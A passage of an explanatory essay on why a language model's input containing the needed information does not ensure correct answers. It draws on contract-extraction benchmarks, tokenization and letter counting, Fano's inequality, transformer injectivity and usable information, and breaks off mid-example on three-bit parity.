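# Why information being present in the input does not predict model competence

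## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training process sets using examples. People often predict whether a model can do a task by looking at its input, reasoning that a capable model should produce the answer if the input contains everything needed for it. Supporters of camera-only self-driving cars argue this way, as do many buyers of software that answers questions about documents.

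The argument is partly sound. A model can only guess at a fact that neither its input nor its training supplies, so it makes sense to check for the information first. It is less obvious what else the check supports. For example, a company might paste a supply contract into a language model (a model that generates text) and ask how much notice it must give to stop the contract from renewing. Clause 14 sets the period at sixty days. Will the model answer "sixty days"?

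### Premises and conclusion

Written out, the argument for "yes" has two premises:

1. The prompt contains the whole contract, including clause 14.
2. Clause 14 settles the correct answer.

Conclusion: the model will report the notice period correctly.

Both premises describe the contract rather than the model, so they would stay true even if the prompt went to a program that answered "thirty days" to every question. The argument also needs the premise, which people rarely state, that the model turns whatever is available in its input into correct output. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, and whether it succeeds then depends on whether the premise is true of the model in question.

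A common repair is to restrict the premise to capable models. This helps only if "capable" is defined independently of the conclusion. If it means that the model has done well on other tests, the premise is a forecast from those tests to contracts. The forecast may be good, but the evidence for it is mostly the test results, not the presence of the information in the input. If "capable" means able to turn available information into correct answers, the argument is circular because the premise already includes the conclusion.

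Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this case in *ContractEval*. They gave full contracts and a set of questions to 19 models from around mid-2025. One question was "What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?" GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B, the two models whose scores were broken down by question, both scored near zero on it. Across all questions, models wrongly replied that the contract had no relevant clause at rates from 0% to about 31%. An extract counted as correct only if it covered the whole passage that annotators had marked, so some of the failures may be partial successes.

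Nine months later, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) reported very different results in *A Few Good Clauses*. They put 24 whole contracts, one at a time, into the prompts of five leading commercial models and a smaller model built by their employer, the legal-software vendor Onit. They scored each field with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds; 1 is perfect. On the renewal notice period, four of the five commercial models scored 1.000 and the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.750. On a neighbouring field, the termination notice window, the same five scored between 0.61 and 0.77. The study is small. Only a quarter of the contracts in Onit's development data had a renewal notice period, so a perfect score may rest on about six cases. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer only had to overlap the marked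 passage to count as right.

The two studies differ in models, contracts and scoring, so comparing their results does not reliably measure progress. But both included the whole contract in the prompt, and scores still ranged from near zero to perfect. Because the contract was always present, its presence cannot explain why scores were high for some models and fields and low for others.

Correct answers don't prove the missing premise either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) masked one clause in each of 119 recent contracts, and six models still picked the right clause 87% of the time. The study attributes this to models combining expectations about boilerplate with details of the contract at hand. A model that answers "sixty days" may have relied on clause 14, or on sixty days being a common period in contracts of that kind. If it relied on the common period, it will answer incorrectly when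 a contract sets the period at 45 days.

Supplying information often helps a great deal. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after the models' training. Switching on web search raised accuracy in checking claims in every configuration, by 27 to 42 percentage points. The objection is only to treating the presence of information as sufficient for a correct answer, and it would stand even if a model got 99 contracts in 100 right. How often a model turns available information into a correct answer has to be measured for each task and each model.

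### Information in the input and information from training

The argument concerns information in the input at the time of use, not information learned in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a model's weights encode information about its training data, and that this determines which text the model treats as probable. A model can name the capital of France from the question alone, but the prompt has to supply the notice period in a contract signed last week.

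We learn little about how well a model uses its training or its prompt from a test that mixes the two. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate them. Domain experts wrote 500 bodies of reference material containing invented, altered or very obscure knowledge, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the material, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so training supplied almost none of the knowledge needed. With everything necessary in the prompt, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models may do much better, and the tasks are far harder than copying out a number of days (one kind requires the model to decide cases under a fictional country's legal system), but for those ten models the presence of the information was a poor predictor of success.

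### From the contract to the answer

Training sets the weights by lowering a number, the training loss, that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. In the first and longest phase of training a language model, the desired output is simply the next piece of text in a document. The loss is the average, over all positions *t* in the training text, of

−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

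where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece *x*ₜ that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and lower probabilities cost more. Developers then usually train the model further on example dialogues and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The loss never measures "makes full use of the input" as such. It scores outputs on the training examples, and any internal method that brings it down will do.

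The pieces of text are called tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word and has an ID number. The model works on vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for these IDs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of the letters b-a-t, which enter the model as the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The model receives the contract as a sequence of numbers rather than as the page of headings and numbered clauses that the company's lawyer sees. The context is the whole sequence up to the point where the answer begins, so it includes the contract, the question and any instructions.

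*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes what happens next. The tokens pass through several dozen layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every position in the sequence, and a mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position. If the question follows the contract, the word "sixty" in clause 14 can affect the answer only by influencing that last position, either directly or through the positions in between.

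A model's internal states at a given layer are its representation of the input at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a representation, such as whether the notice period is thirty, sixty or ninety days. If the probe succeeds, researchers call the property decodable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe may pick up something that is only correlated with the property, as when it predicts a word's grammatical category from the word's identity.

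Competence means giving correct outputs reliably over a stated range of inputs, such as all English-language supply contracts of up to a hundred pages, however they phrase the clause. The range has to include the conditions of actual use, as the account of reliability in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) also requires. Competence requires consistency as well as average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A model that gets a notice period right in half of its runs scores 0, and one that gets it right in 90% of them scores 0.64. A model that is wrong every time scores 1, so consistency indicates competence only when accuracy is also high. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the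 paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Cognitive scientists often use "competence" differently, to mean an underlying capacity that may not show in performance on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies that distinction to language models, which can fail a test because of the prompt's format or the required form of the answer. Similar caution applies to reliability, since one answer about a notice period, right or wrong, does not show whether a model succeeds over the range.

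### The conditions between presence and competence

The missing premise combines several claims, and different evidence bears on each. For a model to report notice periods competently because contracts state them, the following conditions must hold.

| Condition | How it could fail for clause 14 | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information reaches the model | The software cuts the contract off at clause 12 | The exact tokens that the model received |
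| The model can extract it | The period follows only from a long calculation over definitions and amendments | Theory of what the model can compute; tests with predictors of limited power |
| Training rewarded extracting it | "Thirty days" was nearly always right in the training examples | The training data and loss; cases where the easy guess is wrong |
| The model represents it | The internal states are the same for sixty days and ninety | Probes |
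| The model uses it | The states differ, but the answer does not depend on the difference | Interventions, which change the clause or an internal state and hold the rest fixed |
| It stays used when conditions change | The answer is right when the clause comes last and wrong when it sits mid-document | Repeated tests with varied position, length and wording |

A model can lack information because it did not open the page that contains it. Walters and colleagues asked models to check outdated claims about athletes. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page in a list of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases, and in all 14 it had opened no page. It endorsed none when the same page was in the prompt, so its errors came entirely from not having the information in its input. For a smaller model, qwen3-8b, putting the page in the prompt only halved the errors, from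 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

Extraction is separate from presence because information can be present in a form that is hard to recover. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina. Its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could recover it. The measure called usable information makes this distinction precise by counting only what a restricted family of predictors can recover. The condition about training is looser than the others, since a model may learn a skill as a by-product of something else that lowered the loss. But if guessing "thirty days" lowered the loss as much as reading the clause, training did not favour reading it.

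A property can also be decodable from a model's internal states without the model using it. In Laubrock's experiments, language models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' internal states separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A probe alone is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the information. To test this, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information inside the network and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

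*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) puts part of this sequence into mathematics. Let *V* be the true value, *W* the prompt, *H* the internal state from which the model answers, and *Y* the answer, so that

*V* → *W* → *H* → *Y*.

Mutual information, *I*(*V*;*H*), is the number of bits by which knowing *H* reduces uncertainty about *V*, for an observer with unlimited computation. Each step in the sequence can lose information about *V* but cannot add any, so the ratio *I*(*V*;*Y*) / *I*(*V*;*H*) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose notice periods of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days are equally likely, so there are two bits of uncertainty. If the internal state distinguishes all four but the model always answers "30 days", the state carries two bits, the answer carries none, and the ratio is 0. The ratio does not measure correctness, because a model that always swapped 30 with 60 and 90 with 120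 would score 1 while getting every answer wrong.

When a model has to cite its evidence, its outputs alone can narrow down where it failed. The scheme in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares the cited passages with the correct ones. In the contract example, a model might cite the wrong clause (a localization failure), cite clause 14 but miss the amendment that changes it (selection), cite both but combine them wrongly (integration), or cite the right text but still give the wrong answer, "ninety days" (conversion). This comparison takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals, but a model can cite a clause that played no part in its answer.

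Even a model that uses information in its input under one wording of a prompt may fail to use it under another. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. A model that finds the period in 95 of 100 contracts with the original question and in 76 with a paraphrase scores 0.8, although the contracts are the same both times.

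## Checking that the information is in what the model receives

The first condition depends only on the input, so anyone who can see the input can check it before running a model. Information theory makes the check precise and shows how much we can conclude when an input passes.

### Mutual information

Write *X* for the input, *Y* for the correct answer and *Ŷ* for the model's output. The entropy of *Y* is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the input:

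*H*(*Y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ (1/*p*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 2 bits for the four equally likely notice periods considered earlier. If 90% of contracts use thirty days and the other three periods share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.63 bits, because a guess of thirty days is usually right. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the input. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

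*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

A contract that settles the notice period leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information equals the whole of *H*(*Y*).

No later step can add to this amount, a rule called the data processing inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) states that if the output depends on the correct answer only through the input, then *I*(*Y*;*Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*). This condition doesn't hold for a model that saw the same contract in training, because its output can also depend on the answer through its weights. Such a model might give a notice period that the prompt doesn't contain.

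Processing can still seem to add information, as when a program decrypts a message. Nottingham argues in a blog post on the inequality that the added information comes from the choice of program. An attacker who tries every key still has to recognise which result is plain text, and that requires knowledge of the language that isn't in the message. The same applies well beyond encryption. Mutual information measures what an observer could infer from an input if they already knew how inputs and answers are related, but a model has to learn that relationship.

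### What presence implies about errors

In the early 1950s Robert Fano derived a limit on how often any predictor can be right. Let *P*ₑ be the probability that the output is wrong and *M* the number of possible answers. Fano's inequality is

*H*(*Y*|*Ŷ*) ≤ *H*₂(*P*ₑ) + *P*ₑ log₂(*M* − 1),

where *H*₂(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability *p*. Scarlett and Cevher explain it by imagining someone who knows the output and wants the correct answer. That person can first ask whether the output is right, which accounts for the first term. If it is wrong, the person must still find out which of the other *M* − 1 answers is correct.

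Take a yes/no question, such as whether a contract renews automatically, with both answers equally common. Then *H*(*Y*) = 1 bit, and the second term disappears because log₂ 1 = 0. Suppose the input carries 0.5 bits about the answer:

1. By the data processing inequality, the output carries at most 0.5 bits about the answer.
2. At least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty therefore remain, so *H*₂(*P*ₑ) ≥ 0.5.
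3. Since *H*₂(0.11) ≈ 0.5, the error rate is at least about 11%.

No predictor, however large, can have an error rate below 11%. But a model that always answers "yes" receives the same input and is wrong 50% of the time. Raising the mutual information to a full bit lowers the minimum error rate to zero, while this model's error rate stays at 50%.

Even the best predictor may not reach the minimum error rate. If the input is the true label, flipped at random in 11% of cases, copying it gives an error rate of 11%. If instead half of the inputs correctly state the label and the other half are unrelated to it, the inputs still carry 0.5 bits on average, but the best possible error rate is 25%, because a predictor has to guess on half of them.

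Finding that information is missing from the input therefore supports a much stronger forecast than finding that it is present. A model that lacks the information must make errors at some minimum rate, while giving it the information removes only one reason to expect errors.

### Ways to establish presence

Nobody knows the full joint distribution of contracts and notice periods, so people usually check that the information is present by showing that the answer can be obtained from the input. The simplest test is to have a person answer from the same input. If a lawyer reads the contract and answers sixty days, the contract presumably contains the notice period, though the lawyer may have unknowingly filled a gap in the text by knowing what "either party may elect not to renew" means and which periods are customary. In that case, the test shows that the contract and a legal education are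 enough together. A failed test can also mislead, since a person's inability to read an encrypted file doesn't show that the file contains no information.

A program that computes the answer is a stricter test, because anyone can inspect what it uses. But the program still contains knowledge of its own. For example, a ten-line script can find the notice period in a contract if its author listed the phrases that introduce one, and that list is knowledge the contract doesn't supply. The program also has to run on the same input the model receives. If the model receives text in another form, a script that counts letters in a string doesn't show that the count can be computed from that form.

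Shortening the input can show where the information is. If clause 14 alone is enough to answer the question, the rest of the contract isn't needed. But whoever cut the contract down to clause 14 knew where to look, and the cut reveals part of the answer to the model. A shortened version can also omit an amendment that changes the period, and so support an answer that the full contract contradicts. Both problems affect any judgement that a passage is sufficient, including the labels researchers attach to documents when they test models on supplied facts.

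All these demonstrations are more convincing when the correct answer varies. A lawyer who correctly reports a sixty-day period for one contract may have guessed, but one who correctly reports the different periods in forty contracts almost certainly read the contracts.

### Token numbers and spelling

Someone who asks how many r's there are in "strawberry" sees ten letters. According to 16x Prompt's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, OpenAI's GPT-4 receives three token numbers:

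| Token number | Spelling | Letter r |
|---|---|---|
| 496 | str | 1 |
| 675 | aw | 0 |
| 15717 | berry | 2 |

Only the first column is in the input. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. The resulting vocabularies differ between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the model.

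16x Prompt goes too far in concluding that the model can't count the r's because it doesn't process individual letters. Each token number has exactly one spelling, so the three numbers leave no uncertainty about the letters, and the mutual information between input and spelling is as high as it can be. The input doesn't include the table that links numbers to spellings. A program with that table could count the r's from the numbers alone, but a language model has to have learned the relevant rows in training.

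Models do learn much of the table, although nobody gives it to them. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained probes to tell from a token's embedding (the vector that stands for it when it enters the model) whether the token contains a given letter. They balanced the examples so that guessing would score 50%, and matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, since long tokens contain more letters of every kind. The probes scored 84.0% on GPT-J and 75.5% on the older GPT-2. (Earlier, higher figures for these models turned out to cover only the letter z.)

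To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained a small model on altered text. With ordinary web text, its probe accuracy was 66.7%. When they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, which preserved the grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8%. When they scrambled all the letters, accuracy was still 58.2%, even though no words were left. The tokeniser caused this. If it merges b with c before c with d, it will split "abcd" into "a" and "bcd", never into "ab" and "cd", so the order in which tokens appear gives clues about their letters. With a purpose-built tokeniser, the probe scored 62.4% on scrambled text, and 50.1% after they swapped the tokens at random.

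Embeddings don't hold complete spellings, however. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, probed four models of about 7 billion parameters. In three of them, a non-linear probe could recover a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time, but later letters progressively less often. A linear probe couldn't extract the letters. Yet when shown a few examples, LLaMA3-8B, one of the four models, spelled 94.41% of tokens correctly, while the weakest, Amber-6.7B, spelled only 58.86% correctly. In LLaMA3-8B's middle and later layers, the next letter became much easier to decode. This is partly to be expected, because the probes read the state from which the model was about to write that letter.

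Another approach is to add each token's spelling to the input. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives each of a token's first 16 bytes a learned vector marked with the byte's position, combines these vectors, and averages the result with the token's ordinary embedding. This does not increase the number of tokens in the text.

### How well models count letters

*Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most 2024 models miscounted letters about half the time. In June 2026, Google's AI Overview was still finding P's in the word "Google". Small open models did worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random answers.

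Correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the example is famous. In August 2025, the blogger minimaxir (2025) repeatedly asked a range of models this question, and every model but Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. minimaxir suspected that the question was in the training data, so also asked how many b's are in "blueberry". GPT-5 Chat's results on that question were strange enough that minimaxir rechecked its raw outputs.

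A broader test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), gave simple string tasks to eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to state the length of a string. Without written-out reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that were a single token to 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 95.8% for the 27-billion-parameter one when both were given four examples. The hardest task was to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words. A program can do either task in a line or two, but the best model copied the right characters 6.75% of the time.

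Larni and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to tokenisation. The fall in accuracy doesn't establish this by itself, because words with more tokens are also longer. Their comparison with random strings is better evidence. The random strings were as long as the English words but split into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2, so the model had less hidden spelling to recall. Most of the 197 comparisons across models and tasks showed no significant difference, but random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. If familiarity mattered most, the random strings would have been harder.

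Tokenization may not explain every error on character tasks, because a model can identify every letter in a word and still miscount them. In *CharBench* (2025), models averaged 50.3% on character tasks, and their accuracy on the counting tasks depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word split into tokens.

### Image downsizing and truncation

A token number can replace the token's spelling because the spelling can be recovered from the number. Other steps between the user and the model permanently remove information.

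Cutting an image into patches doesn't necessarily lose information. Models commonly divide a picture into squares of about 16 by 16 pixels and turn each one into a vector. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* set out to argue that this discards pixel-level detail, but came to doubt it. With three colour values per pixel, a patch contains 768 numbers, and a vector of that length can hold them all.

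Shrinking the image before the model receives it, by contrast, can destroy information. Suppose software reduces a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750. Each new pixel replaces sixteen old ones, and a printed digit that was 12 pixels tall is now 3 pixels tall. If a 3 and an 8 now look identical, the reduced image carries no information about which it was, and by the data processing inequality no later step can recover it. A person who reads the digit in the original is using a different input from the model's. The same is true of the human driver whom people cite in the dispute over car cameras, unless the car's computer receives as much detail as the driver's eyes.

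Truncation does the same to text. If the software cuts the contract off at clause 12, and the remaining text gives no clue to which of the four equally likely notice periods applies, Fano's inequality becomes 2 ≤ *H*₂(*P*ₑ) + *P*ₑ log₂ 3. This holds only when the error rate *P*ₑ is 75%, so every model has that error rate. Clues in real contracts would lower it, but the model would be inferring the period rather than reading it.

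The user may see no sign of this, since the screen still shows the whole photograph or contract. To catch it, a tester can recover what the model received, by turning its token numbers back into text or saving the image after resizing, and check again whether the information is there.

### General relativity from a falling apple

Arguments from presence are most extreme when they assume a model with no limits on its computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which humanity receives a few million bits from another universe and works out much of that universe's physics. In the commentary, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one.

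Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. The first limit hardly matters here. A bound in Scarlett and Cevher implies that picking one theory out of a million, with at most a 10% chance of error, takes at least 17 yes/no observations, and one uncompressed frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels holds about 22 million bits. The dispute is over whether those bits give any information about the law of gravity.

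The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that almost none of them do. titotal grants that a superintelligence could infer solid objects and three-dimensional space from a couple of frames, and acceleration from three. But three positions give only one value for the acceleration, so even checking that it is constant takes a fourth frame.

Under Newton's law of gravity, masses also attract each other, but a webcam can't detect this between apples. titotal considers two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze exerts about 0.02 newtons. Each apple would accelerate at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and move a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) If a pixel covers a millimetre, the movement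 is nearly a million times too small to see, so the camera shows two apples falling side by side with no visible pull between them.

Simpler theories fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might naturally accelerate downwards. Newton's theory requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Its inverse-square rule makes gravity about three parts in ten million stronger at the end of a one-metre fall than at the start, which no webcam could measure. The tests that favoured Einstein over Newton relied on even smaller effects, such as the 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight passing the sun.

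Bayes' rule shows what follows. For two theories *A* and *B* and data *D*,

*P*(*A*|*D*) / *P*(*B*|*D*) = [*P*(*D*|*A*) / *P*(*D*|*B*)] × [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)].

When both theories predict the frames equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so seeing the frames doesn't change the odds between them.

titotal ends with a trick. The post includes a picture of an apple and one of grass and invites readers to look for relativity in them, then reveals that both are computer-generated, by software with no such physics in it. This settles the matter for those two pictures. It leaves open what a photograph of a real apple contains, and the better replies in the comments concern exactly that.

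Several commenters suggested starting from light rather than motion, because shadows, reflections and the slight separation of colours at edges depend on optics, which might lead to electromagnetism and then to relativity. titotal answered that a camera records only three broad colour channels, which is too little to reconstruct a spectrum. Others argued that the existence of apples, cameras and someone to point them is evidence, since few possible laws of physics would produce any of these. That is a fair point about a real scene, but it relies on working out which laws permit life, which the frames don't show.

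In the most interesting reply, one commenter wrote that Newton's theory looks like the natural default to people who learned it first, but that a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's about as simple. titotal responded that electromagnetism and the speed of light gave Einstein strong reasons to prefer his theory, and that three frames don't provide those reasons. The commenter largely agreed and declined to defend the claim about three frames.

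If that reply is right, Yudkowsky's claim holds as worded, but the apple isn't what makes it true. His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. The reasoner therefore has a computable version of general relativity among its hypotheses before the webcam is switched on, and three frames of a falling apple do almost nothing to raise it above Newton's theory or a constant downward pull.

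## Checking that the model could extract it

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model almost never loses any information about its prompt, at least in exact arithmetic. A contract that reaches the model intact can therefore pass through dozens of layers without losing any information, even though many of the operations inside them, taken alone, turn several different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector to a standard size and so discards its original size.

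### Why different prompts leave different states

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. For almost every setting of the weights, any two different prompts produce different final-layer states at the last position. In other words, the mapping from prompts to these states is injective.

For two prompts *s* and *s*′, write *r*(*s*; θ) for the last state that a model with weights θ produces, and let

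*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖².

The two states coincide exactly when *h*(θ) = 0. The proof shows that this practically never happens:

1. Every operation in the model is analytic, which means that around any point a power series gives its value. *h* is therefore analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area.
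2. *h* is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, some weights make the last state depend directly on that token. If they first differ earlier, some weights make the last position attend almost entirely to that place.
3. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, which lands on a set with no volume with probability zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a coincidence is still zero.

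A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so the result extends from one pair to all of them at once.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU (which excludes the common function ReLU, because it has a corner), moderate gradient steps, and unlimited numerical precision. The guarantee also fails if an engineer deliberately gives two tokens the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six real models and found no pair with the same final state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two final states were 0.62 apart, against a threshold of 0.000001 for counting them as equal.

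The theorem holds both before and after training. A newly initialised network that outputs gibberish retains the whole contract in its last state, as does a model that reports every notice period correctly and one that has learned to answer "thirty days" to everything. Retention therefore doesn't show whether a model is competent. The theorem also implies that a model's states for a sixty-day contract and a ninety-day contract are almost never exactly equal, so saying that the model represents the notice period is informative only if it means that a reader of limited power, such as a probe, can tell those states apart.

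### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that rebuilds the prompt from a model's internal states. It needs the states at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, this takes at most about a million tries. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of that length exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

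The theorem guarantees that the last state alone determines the prompt, but finding it by trying every 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts. The paper leaves an efficient method for this case to future work.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer and trained a second network to rebuild 512-token passages from its last state, using a realistic amount of compute (about a day on one modern chip). The second network recovered 5.01% of the tokens when the transformer had been trained to predict text and 4.67% when it had no training at all. Guessing common words may account for some of both figures. When Badger instead trained the transformer to make its input recoverable, the figure rose to 33.5%. A single state can therefore hold much more accessible information than training on next-token prediction puts there.

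How much of the input can be recovered also depends on how extensive the search is. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's final-layer states at all positions. With twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5%, although the states held the same information both times.

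### What rounding can destroy

Computers round numbers, so exact injectivity can't hold for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's last state consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states, while the model's vocabulary allows about 2⁶⁷⁹⁰⁰ sequences of 4,000 tokens. Some of those sequences must share a state, though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody would type.

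Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, found that models can also fail on a simpler kind of input, when they have to distinguish a long run of ones from the same run with one more 1 at the end. Attention forms weighted averages over the sequence, and an extra 1 changes an average over *n* ones less as *n* grows. The paper proves that if the model's information about position fades with distance, its last states for the two runs become arbitrarily close. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Once rounding makes the two states equal, the model must give both runs the same count, so at least one count is wrong.

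In the open model Gemma 7B, the difference between the states came close to the limit of precision after only about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". They could not inspect Gemini's states, so lost precision is only a plausible explanation for this error. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 helped considerably, so the model could still extract the zero under a different prompt.

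Ordinary text seems much safer. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, took 100,000 web texts and film reviews and found no two that shared a last state in the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, which ran in bfloat16. Rounding the states to 8 bits produced no coincidences either, while rounding them to 4 bits produced a few. von Strauss also derives a condition under which rounding is harmless. If the closest two states are a distance *m* apart and each contains *d* numbers, rounding to multiples of δ can't merge them as long as

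δ < *m* / √*d*.

For the Llama-3.1-8B prompts that were at least 0.62 apart, any δ below about 0.01 is safe.

These results limit the theorem but don't overturn it. The part about training no longer strictly applies, because rounded weights form a finite grid on which every point has zero volume. Von Strauss also found that the hardest pairs of texts moved closer together as the texts grew longer, and the longest had only about a thousand tokens, far fewer than many contracts. Still, rounding explains miscounting a long row of ones much better than it explains misreporting a notice period.

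### A definition of usable information

If the last state nearly always determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the answer, mutual information can't explain why one model answers and another doesn't. Mutual information assumes an observer who can carry out any computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces that observer with one whose computation is limited. Its definition has three steps.

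The first step is to choose a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors the observer may use. It might contain all logistic regressions, or all settings of a particular network's weights. Each predictor *f* turns an input *x* into probabilities *f*[*x*] for the possible answers, and gives probabilities *f*[∅] when it receives no input. The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so that extra information can never make the best prediction worse.

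The second step is to find the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

*H*_V(*Y*|*X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)].

Here "inf" means the lowest loss that the predictors can approach, even if none reaches it. The loss is the one used to train language models, measured in bits. Xu and colleagues call the result the conditional *V*-entropy, and *H*_V(*Y*|∅) is the same quantity computed without the input.

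The third step is to subtract:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*|∅) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*).

Usable information, or *V*-information, is the number of bits by which the input improves the best prediction that a family of predictors, *V*, can make. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with a fixed bell-shaped error distribution, it equals, up to scale, the *R*² of a linear regression.

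### Three-bit parity

Let the input be three independent fair bits, and let the answer *Y* be 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *H*(*Y*) = 1 bit. The input completely determines *Y*, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit.

Now let *V* be the logistic regressions on the raw bits. Each predicts

*p*(*Y* = 1) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*),

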